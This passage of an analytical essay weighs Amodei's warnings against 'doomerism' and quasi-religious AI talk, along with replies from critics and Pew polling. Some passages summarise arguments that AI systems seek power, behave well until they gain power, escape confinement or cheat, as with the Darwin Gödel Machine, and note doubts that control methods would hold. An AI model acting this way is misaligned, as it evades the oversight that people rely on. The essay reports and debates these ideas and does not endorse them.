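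Finally, he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. People who discuss radical futures tend to bring in uploaded minds, space exploration and a cyberpunk mood. Amodei thinks this tone makes the claims feel unreal and carries hidden assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, so that the result reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He does not say that such futures are impossible.

Amodei wrote about the benefits anyway, because he thought people needed hope as well as fear. He did not entirely avoid grandiosity. In 2026 he recalled that writing the earlier essay had felt like giving form to "surpassingly beautiful music" that had echoed in his head for years.

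### The attack on doomerism

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's first piece of advice on discussing AI risk is to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "false and self-fulfilling", presumably because people who are sure of losing don't try to win. He also uses it for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In a footnote, he links this to his 2024 complaint, saying that he considers prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

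Amodei's evidence is the backlash that followed the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024. He blames it on sensational voices, often on social media, who called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The issue became culturally polarised and then gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions, although the danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He concludes that people should discuss the risks in sober, factual terms that will still hold up when political fashions change. He wants governments to begin with limited rules and pass stronger ones only if stronger evidence appears.

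He says that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, and he doesn't name anyone he considers a doomer. But he does say that many doomers hold a particular argument:

1. Developers train a model to pursue many different goals in many different settings.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of those goals.
3. The model therefore learns to seek power, or learns to reason in a way that leads it to seek power.
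4. In the real world, the model seeks power at humanity's expense.

Amodei thinks people mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his view, the argument depends on a model single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal, but real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still worries about a weaker version, in which the strange behaviour models develop in training turns destructive for reasons nobody predicted.

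Amodei says little about why grandiose talk does harm. His complaint seems to rest on four claims, some much stronger than others.

### Whether religious framing shields beliefs from evidence

People can keep believing a prophecy despite almost any evidence. If the disaster doesn't happen when predicted, believers move the date and treat a long period of safety as the calm before it. Someone who thought about AI this way could learn nothing from a good safety test. Someone who expected AI to bring salvation would have the same problem if they treated every failure as a delay.

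This is a bad way to think, but people who use religious language don't necessarily think this way. Asking what would change their minds is a better test than looking at their language. Amodei passes, at least in what he writes. He lists ways he could be wrong, starting with the possibility that AI advances more slowly than he imagines, and he says that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence of safety.

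Many people who are more alarmed than Amodei would also pass. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, published detailed predictions about 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) disagree with him about where AI is heading but call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They also report that he conceded that his predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a concession that people defending a prophecy rarely make.

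Sober language can protect a belief just as well as grandiose language can. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to Amodei's essay, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, a critic of the AI companies. Stewart says the companies define "empirical evidence" so narrowly that they can only keep building and see what happens. He also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof, so that critics have to prove that a project will destroy the world before anyone changes course. A company that reasons this way could sound calm and still be as hard to persuade as someone who talks like a prophet.

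### Whether talk of a mission makes companies look entitled to decide

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. If both claims were true, the public could neither refuse the technology nor choose someone else to manage it. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence, which it calls "the argument to end all arguments". The institute, which studies the power of the tech industry, thinks the idea gives discussion of AI a "veneer of inevitability", on the reasoning that if one company doesn't build it, another will.

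The worry predates ChatGPT. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the vision of autonomous systems outperforming people tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". Bucar (2026) argued in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that tech leaders' "eschatology", or beliefs about the end of the world, shapes the development of AI behind closed doors.

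But companies get most of this power from owning the models. A company that trained the same models and never mentioned humanity would make the same decisions and attract less attention. Dramatic warnings can also work against the company, because people who hear that a product might kill them will probably ask who allowed it to be built. Amodei encourages such questions when he points out that AI companies could "brainwash" their enormous numbers of users and says that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

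The argument against grandiose talk is most convincing when a company uses its mission as a reason not to wait for permission, as in "We have to build this before somebody worse does." The people who would bear the risk may well disagree, but the company goes ahead regardless.

### Whether an extravagant tone repels listeners

At least two other explanations of the backlash compete with Amodei's. Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He thinks time helped them, because people took the absence of a disaster as a sign that the warnings were overblown. He says opponents of regulation used far more sensational language than the people they attacked, and cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". Mowshowitz concedes that campaigners made mistakes. He thought at the time that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in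 AI development was one, and that several proposed laws would have covered models too small to need regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Opposition to the AI safety movement came together in 2024, largely over a safety bill in California. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many in this second group thought the government was exceeding its authority because the case for the bill rested on premises they didn't share. Even a soberly worded bill would have met the same objection from them if it had rested on the same premises.

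We can't test whether calmer posts in 2023 would have changed the outcome, and all three accounts may be partly right. But Amodei concedes that the public is very worried about AI, which fits poorly with his theory. If the tone repelled listeners in general, ordinary people should have lost interest too. The backlash he describes seems to have occurred mainly among politicians and the people who lobby them.

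Some critics object to science fiction for a different reason. Matthew Butterick is a lawyer who represents authors and others suing AI companies over copyright. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls science fiction scenarios "a vessel for fear" and says they don't help anyone find realistic policies. He still thinks that AI systems hacking their way out of confinement is plausible and already happening, and he has long considered a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malicious machine. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly argues that the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype both rely on "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and the law. These objections would apply even if dramatic warnings drew large crowds, because those crowds could still demand the wrong thing.

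### Whether saving the world crowds out helping people

When the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked why something needed to be an existential risk to matter. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* (2023) quotes her as puzzled that people needed a "saving the world" narrative when they could "just help the next person". Someone could believe everything Amodei says about powerful AI and still agree with her, because she makes no claim here about what AI can do.

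One reply to Raji is that if AI might kill everyone, reducing the risk does help the next person. The strength of this reply depends on how large the risk is and whether anyone knows how to reduce it. Raji's approach has an advantage here, because someone who helps a person today can usually find out whether it worked.

Critics often add that warnings distract the public from present harms. A grand story can also discourage practical work among the people who believe it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give an example from medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Many enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his colleagues think both sides stop too early, because someone could be working out how to make drug testing faster. People who expect a superintelligence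 to solve that problem have little reason to work on it themselves.

They cite Amodei's prediction of a century of progress within a few years as one example of this attitude. This is somewhat unfair, because he discusses the obstacles at length in the essay they link to, and even criticises the delays in clinical trials. He and his critics disagree about how quickly AI could get round such obstacles.

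The remedies for large and ordinary harms can also conflict. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those companies more control over the market. Making models freely available would spread that control more widely, but could release something that nobody can stop. A government can't fully pursue both policies. Restricting AI because of a danger that turns out not to exist would needlessly worsen inequality, but making it freely available when the danger is real could have much worse consequences.

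### What Bender and Hanna accept about AI

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack AI hype in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Bender objects even to the term "artificial intelligence", which Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces to a proposal for a 1956 research project at Dartmouth. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would group several unrelated research problems, appeal to funders, and distinguish their work from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. She therefore considers the term marketing from its first use. She also argues that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines benefit from their audience's familiarity with fictional ones. Amodei, by contrast, worries that science fiction makes claims about AI harder to believe.

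Bender accepts that many of the individual systems exist, including those that predict protein shapes, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe speech, and generate text and images. But she denies that they form one coherent technology. She told Vice in 2023 that the extinction statement made the companies' products look far more powerful and effective than they were.

The history is useful, but the argument against lumping everything together has weakened. A single language model can now translate, write software and solve previously open mathematical problems, which makes it much more natural to speak of one general technology. McCarthy's motives in 1956 don't change that, just as the fact that a critic of the theory coined the name "Big Bang" had no bearing on how the universe began.

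### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept far more about AI than Bender does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they reject the habit, common to utopian and dystopian visions, of treating AI like "a separate species". They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

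Their argument is about the delay between improvements in AI models and the effects on the world. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly adapt to make good use of them. Most benefits and harms arrive late in this process. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before it saved them much. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

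Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. In their view, a very capable system is dangerous only if it acquires power. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they try to give the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from it, with protections such as financial controls, safety regulation and better computer security. These would also help against human criminals.

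Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 percent estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch many dangerous systems. If a robot robbed a shop because someone asked it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

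A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass that test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this possibility as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. The two sides disagree about whether those methods would work on a system much more capable than its overseers.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals are slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The companies that build AI are bolder still. They face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so slow adoption in hospitals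 and factories would not stop them from using AI to build better AI.

This seems to me the best reply to the normal technology view, and the evidence for it has grown since. The AI Futures Project would have predicted METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's role in AI research would probably increase gradually. The project agrees, but points out that the slope of Mount Everest is gradual too and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". It defends superintelligence as a coherent idea by arguing that although nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

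The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) found that they had similar expectations for the near term and that both regarded AI as mostly a normal tool until a much stronger form appears.

By November 2026 the normal technology camp had moved somewhat closer to its opponents in emphasis. In announcing STABL, a new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still think people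 and organisations will set the pace of change, but they now say those organisations need serious reform.

Kapoor and colleagues also accuse many AI chief executives of "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will transform society by sweeping every obstacle aside. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief, because these critics focus on slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Amodei similarly groups prophets of salvation with prophets of doom, but Kapoor and colleagues include him in their criticism.

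### Whether "quasi-religious" answers an argument

A claim can resemble religion and still be true. The first nuclear bomb worked, and J. Robert Oppenheimer said its test had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture about Death, the destroyer of worlds. "AI could kill everyone" sounds grandiose whether or not it is true, so its grandiosity is little evidence either way.

World-ending language is only weak evidence that a warning is wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who are wrong about a catastrophe use such language 90 percent of the time, and people who are right use it 60 percent of the time because some of them are more cautious. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was real should lower that to about 7 percent after hearing such language. If both groups use it equally often, the estimate shouldn't change.

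Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that Amodei conflates the idea that the risk is very high with the sensational people who hold it. Amodei would presumably object to being grouped with every sensational person who thinks the risk is low. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent. He expects that AI systems could automate AI research and quickly lead to systems far beyond human ability. Present methods of control would probably fail on these, because people could not understand what the systems were doing even after a long investigation. He thinks Amodei relies too heavily on the behaviour of current models, which may be a poor guide to the behaviour of much stronger ones. Greenblatt could be wrong about any of this, but calling it quasi-religious doesn't help anyone identify the errors.

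Mowshowitz is blunter and calls "doomerism" a slur. He thinks Amodei misdescribes the pessimists' argument by saying it assumes a single narrow goal. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the example of an AI that wants only paperclips just makes the mechanics easier to follow. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would be as dangerous, because power helps with all of them. This addresses Amodei's claim about a single goal, but not his broader complaint that such theories have been bad at predicting what models do.

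Mowshowitz thinks restraint also has a drawback, because it lets readers avoid what they would prefer not to hear. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could have written that everyone might die. Mowshowitz also finds it "pretty rich" that the head of a company called Anthropic complains about religious language in an essay that opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*.

In Amodei's defence, he exempted people who think about the risk soberly, and someone who gives a 40 percent chance of takeover doesn't believe that doom is inevitable. But he gives no test for applying his broader definition of doomerism, and because he names nobody, readers can't check whom it fits. He argues against the pessimists elsewhere in the essay, but the label mainly gives people a reason not to read the pessimists' own arguments.

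### Building the technology he warns about

Amodei thinks it is dangerous to view companies as shaping the world on their own, and he runs a company whose decisions could affect everyone. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d’Ancona (2026) accuses the company of making "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" while its stock market flotation and the speed of the technology bring one closer. The New Republic accuses Amodei of grandiosity in the title of its article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*.

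In his 2026 essay, Amodei answers that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. He thinks the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would restrict those countries' access to chips, which might slow them by a few years. The democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully under common laws. His position here is fairly consistent, since he objects to companies acting alone and asks governments to pass rules that would bind his own company too.

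But every AI company can give the same answer. If five companies each continue because the other four would, all five continue, and each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would have made little difference. The answer also gets weaker as Anthropic pulls further ahead, because it becomes less plausible that others would make the same advances nearly as fast.

Amodei's answer also fits badly with what he says about doom. He rejects the belief that catastrophe is inevitable partly because it is self-fulfilling, but the belief that nobody can slow AI down is self-fulfilling in the same way. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Greenblatt disagreed at the time. He thought that the United States and China could verify and enforce a slowdown, for example by each destroying a large fraction of its computing hardware, but lacked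 the political will. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei himself called for coordination to slow AI progress later that year. If such coordination can work, his January argument for carrying on was too strong.

Even if other companies would build the technology anyway, that only explains why Anthropic takes part, and doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk everyone else should run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They mean this as an objection to strict AI laws, but it applies at least as well to a company that exposes the public to a danger because of its own controversial belief that it can manage that danger. The laws Amodei wants would supply some of the missing public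 consent, but until legislatures pass them, each company decides for itself how much risk to impose.

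## What studies of texts show about religious and heroic language

Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with prophecy long before Amodei objected to the resemblance. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He developed the comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He relies mainly on four books published between 1988 and 2005, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He finds much the same plot in them as in ancient works such as the Book of Revelation and 1 Enoch.

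| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies |
| What comes next | God's purified kingdom | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| What people become | Angelic beings with glorified bodies | Immortal software |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology advance inevitably |

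Geraci doesn't accuse these authors of hiding their faith. Nearly all of them reject the God of the Bible, and Kurzweil openly calls his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci leaves open whether their predictions are right, but he thinks they matter either way because they shape how people discuss robots and which research gets money. Some other authors he reads fit the pattern less well. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

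Geraci also claims that the surrounding culture's Jewish and Christian beliefs caused these hopes. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow man-made objects to be sacred. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". These ideas don't involve an end of the world. The contrast suggests that culture affects how people imagine machines, but Japan and the West differ in many ways besides religion. Most people also want to avoid death, so hopes that technology will prevent it can resemble religious hopes without having come from them.

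### Whether the old plot fits the new essays

Amodei's 2024 essay fits parts of Geraci's pattern. Amodei hopes that today's children will grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy. He suggests that AI could double the human lifespan to 150, after which many people might live as long as they wanted. But he puts mind uploading outside the five to ten years he is writing about. He also says the good outcome will take a huge effort by many people, whereas the books Geraci studied present paradise as inevitable.

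Sam Altman's blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) resembles Kurzweil's work in treating the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence rapidly overtakes human intelligence, as inevitable, but differs on almost everything else. Kurzweil expected people and computers to merge around 2045, whereas Altman expects a gradual change that soon feels routine (Fortune, 2026). Altman predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, although some may "plug in".

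The criteria in the first two rows of the table are also rather easy to meet. A cancer charity meets both, since it thinks that something terrible afflicts innocent people and hopes for a world without it. The promise of a new kind of human being, and the certainty that it will come, do more to distinguish apocalyptic writing from a charity's appeal.

### Blessed by the algorithm

People who have nothing to do with building AI use religious language about it too, often as a joke. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler searched Twitter for the phrase in her title and found 181 tweets, dated from September 2014 to October 2019. She sorted them by hand into seven types:

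1. the success or failure of something the user had posted
2. how well a service's recommendations suited the user
3. luck in gig work, such as driving for Lyft
4. general remarks about being blessed
5. explicit religious elements, such as altars or prayer
6. complaints
7. references to science fiction

Including those that belonged to two types, 26 of the 181 tweets, or about 14 percent, had explicit religious elements beyond the phrase itself. General remarks were the largest type, with 54 tweets. Interest peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive reported hearing the phrase from a Lyft driver. Singler also looked for "cursed by the algorithm" and found only seven examples.

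The study can't show how often people speak religiously about algorithms, because it collected only tweets containing the word "blessed". Measuring that would take a sample of everything people wrote about algorithms. Singler acknowledges that the phrase was rare and doesn't try to prove that it was spreading. The algorithms also mostly chose videos or assigned taxi rides, and were far from superintelligent. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads the article as support for the argument that religious language disproves the theory of disenchantment, the idea that modern societies stop seeing the world as magical. The study's 181 tweets are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

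Singler argues that jokes and metaphors can feed real belief. She describes the Turing Church, a small movement whose co-founder, Giulio Prisco, wants humanity to "build Gods" and become them. Few people who jokingly thanked an algorithm for their video views would have joined, but such jokes make the idea more familiar.

She also discusses an argument by Randall Reed, who notes that people imagine superintelligent AI as all-powerful, all-knowing and present everywhere, like the traditional God. Reed thinks such a machine might come to have godlike power. Singler replies that he overlooks how much these scenarios come from an apocalyptic culture. Both could be right, since a culture can inspire people to imagine a machine that engineers later build. Great power also isn't enough to make something a god. Singler quotes Mitchell Howe, a futurist who in 2002 answered questions about a hypothetical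 AI that would run the world as a systems operator runs a computer. Howe pointed out that it wouldn't want worship, hadn't created the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further than Geraci or Singler. In a 2024 paper, they argue that a family of ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that these ideologies descend from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They call the family TESCREAL, after its seven members:

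- Transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds
- Extropianism, an early form of transhumanism that looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- Cosmism, in its modern form, which has similar hopes for intelligence spreading through the universe
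- Rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- Effective altruism, the attempt to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the distant future

According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read texts by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, used journalists' investigations of the money and connections between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share ancestry, overlapping communities, discriminatory attitudes (including an obsession with IQ) and an eschatology in which AI that shares human values brings utopia and AI that doesn't brings doom. They call these "two sides of the same coin". Torres had made a similar argument for a general audience in *The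 Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces AI's boosters and doomers to common origins.

One objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and his eugenics doesn't make correlation coefficients wrong. If a safety researcher argues that a capable AI system might resist being switched off, her critics need to examine the argument, even if she learned it from someone with repellent opinions about race.

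Gebru and Torres could reply that they are explaining why so much money goes into AGI and so little into more modest systems. History is relevant to that question. But to explain the race to build AGI by an ideology, they would need to show that the people running it hold the ideology and would act differently without it. Quotations from famous people can't show how common a belief is among the thousands of engineers who build these models, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. Commercial competition would explain much of the behaviour, since companies have raced to build railways and smartphones without believing that the end of the world was at stake.

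The label also groups people who want opposite things. Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen both appear on the paper's list of influential figures, although Musk has warned for years that AI could kill people and Andreessen has attacked those who want to regulate it. The label covers effective altruists too, many of whom mainly give money to prevent malaria. It is therefore little help in predicting what someone wants done about AI.

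One of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can't design proper safety tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose. Companies that sell general-purpose models need an answer to this argument.

### Three essays, phrase by phrase

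Geraci chose texts because they were influential or seemed to fit an ideology, as did Gebru and Torres. A reader can also examine a single essay phrase by phrase. The table below classifies phrases from Amodei's two essays and Altman's post as testable claims, metaphors or statements of mission, and some phrases fit more than one category. A testable claim is one that some observation could show to be wrong. A metaphor describes AI or history as something else, and a statement of mission says what people are called to do or become.

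| Phrase | Source | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years" | Amodei, 2024 | testable claim |
| "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei, 2024 | metaphor |
| "a thing of transcendent beauty" | Amodei, 2024 | statement of mission |
| "50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" disrupted in 1–5 years | Amodei, 2026 | testable claim |
| "rite of passage" | Amodei, 2026 | metaphor and mission |
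| "our spirit and our soul" | Amodei, 2026 | statement of mission |
| "0.34 watt-hours" for an average ChatGPT query | Altman, 2025 | testable claim |
| "systems that can figure out novel insights" in 2026 | Altman, 2025 | testable claim |
| "past the event horizon" | Altman, 2025 | metaphor |
| "a brain for the world" | Altman, 2025 | metaphor and mission |

The testable claims vary a good deal in how easily they could be proven wrong. Altman's energy figure is the most precise, although an outsider would need OpenAI's data to check it. He thinks 2026 "will likely" bring systems with novel insights, so readers know what to look for and when. But he says only that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, so a year without them wouldn't contradict him. Amodei's prediction about biology is bold, but the period it covers starts only when powerful AI exists. If medicine has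 barely changed by 2034, he can reasonably say that the period hasn't begun.

Amodei mostly follows his own advice in the body of the 2024 essay. He says that everything in it could easily be wrong and invites experts to write a better version. He spends several paragraphs on what intelligence can't do, writing that it "isn't magic fairy dust" and that "pudding does not unstir". When he predicts the elimination of most cancer, he starts from the fact that cancer death rates have been falling by roughly 2 percent a year.

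The ending is different because it uses religious language. He expects many people to be "literally moved to tears" as old ideals come true together. He compares his values with those of the Culture, an advanced society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, and admits in a footnote that he is "breaking my own rule". He then tells readers that they have the chance to help make a "thing of transcendent beauty" real. He still follows half of his own advice, because he offers them only "some small role" and doesn't cast himself or Anthropic as the saviour.

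The 2026 essay departs from the advice much sooner, in its first paragraph, where Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and says he expects it to show humanity's character. The metaphor makes a disputed decision sound like a stage of growing up. A community arranges a rite of passage so that its young can become adults. The young are supposed to go through it, and the elders know how it ends. But a few companies chose to start building powerful AI, nobody knows how it will end, and many of the people who face the consequences would rather avoid it.

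The conclusion, headed "Humanity's test", returns to the same tone. Amodei imagines the story playing out on "thousands of worlds" and says the result will depend on humanity's character, determination, spirit and soul. In between, he discusses chip exports and progressive taxation, though one section takes its heading from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Amodei writes that he is "focused day and night" on steering everyone away from disaster, and that the first step is for those closest to the technology to tell the truth, as he says he has always tried to do. This gives AI builders, and Amodei himself, a rather heroic part, though he could say that he still avoids treating companies as the heroes because his subject is nearly always humanity. Some of the elevated language was probably deliberate. Axios reported that he wrote the essay to jar people and start a public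 debate, and he says in it that he wants to "jolt people awake".

### What a metaphor can carry

The "event horizon" in Altman's post is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. His opening words therefore imply that nobody can now stop the development of superintelligence, a large claim for which he gives little argument. Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune, treated it as a claim that evidence could support or weaken. He described research on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code and that its researchers had caught trying to cheat. Kahn thought Altman might be right about the event horizon, but he was less sure that what followed would be gentle. Altman can't have meant the metaphor too literally, since he called for slower development in September 2026, which assumes that people can still slow it.

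"A brain for the world" has a similar problem. A body has one brain, which controls it, so the metaphor suggests something grander than the policy Altman describes. He says he wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He also says that the whole industry is building this brain, "not just OpenAI", so he can't be accused of claiming to do it alone.

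Altman's last sentence, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence," doesn't fit any of the three types. It has the form of a blessing, but he asks for an uneventful engineering project. One coder might classify it as mission and another as a joke about prayers, so the number of "religious" phrases counted in the post could depend on who coded it.

Counting words with software would avoid that argument but introduce other errors. The letters "wonder" occur six times in Altman's post, three times meaning marvels, as in "the rate of new wonders", and three times in describing people "wondering when" AI will do something. The software would miss the closing blessing, which contains no religious word. It would also count "prophet", "salvation" and "religious", which appear close together in Amodei's 2024 essay, even though he uses them there to object to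 talking that way.

Word counts can still help check a broad impression. The words "risk", "extinction" and "catastrophe" never appear in Altman's post, a striking change of tone from 2023, when he spoke of "lights out for all of us". The change doesn't show that he had become less worried, since he may have been writing for a different audience or wanted to write something cheerful.

### The critics' own language

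Critics also exaggerate. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says the central thesis of Altman's post seems to be that "AI is all upside", and compares his pronouncements to a teenager's first science fiction novel. The post is very optimistic, but Altman also writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users, and that "some things will go really wrong". He names solving the alignment problem as the first step. A critic could fairly say that he passes over the dangers too quickly.

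Ruby Thelot applies Geraci's work to current talk about AI in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which opens much like a sermon. She writes "Notice the dream being dreamed," then begins three sentences in a row with "They tell us". By the rules used for Amodei and Altman, "dream" is a metaphor, and the instruction to notice it is close to a statement of mission. She also uses "they" for many people who disagree with one another, as if they all said the same thing.

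Gebru and Torres write of a quest to create something "akin to a machine-god". DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, hosts a web page for their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that mocks executives who promise utopia "any day now". Gebru and Torres use religious words as an accusation, so someone who counted the words without reading the sentences would take them for believers.

People who expect a catastrophe don't always sound religious. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, thanked him for sharing his thoughts but objected that "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". That sentence contains no god, prophecy or hero. It also gives no date, probability or description of what "not fine" would look like, so it is harder to test than Altman's estimate of the electricity in a ChatGPT query.

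## What surveys show about public and expert views of AI risk

Amodei's claim that most people underestimate the risks of AI is partly a claim about public opinion, which pollsters have measured. Pew Research Center polls a large panel of Americans recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Since 2021 it has asked how they feel about the growing use of AI in everyday life, and has let them answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the latest are from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

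| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all the increase in concern in Pew's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The totals have hardly changed since then, though AI has improved enormously. This doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped paying attention, because Pew offers only three answers, and a person who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Opposite changes in different age groups also offset each other in the totals. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 to 55 percent, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 percent.

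In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent expected it to be negative and 16 percent positive, while most of the rest expected it to be equally positive and negative. In the same survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

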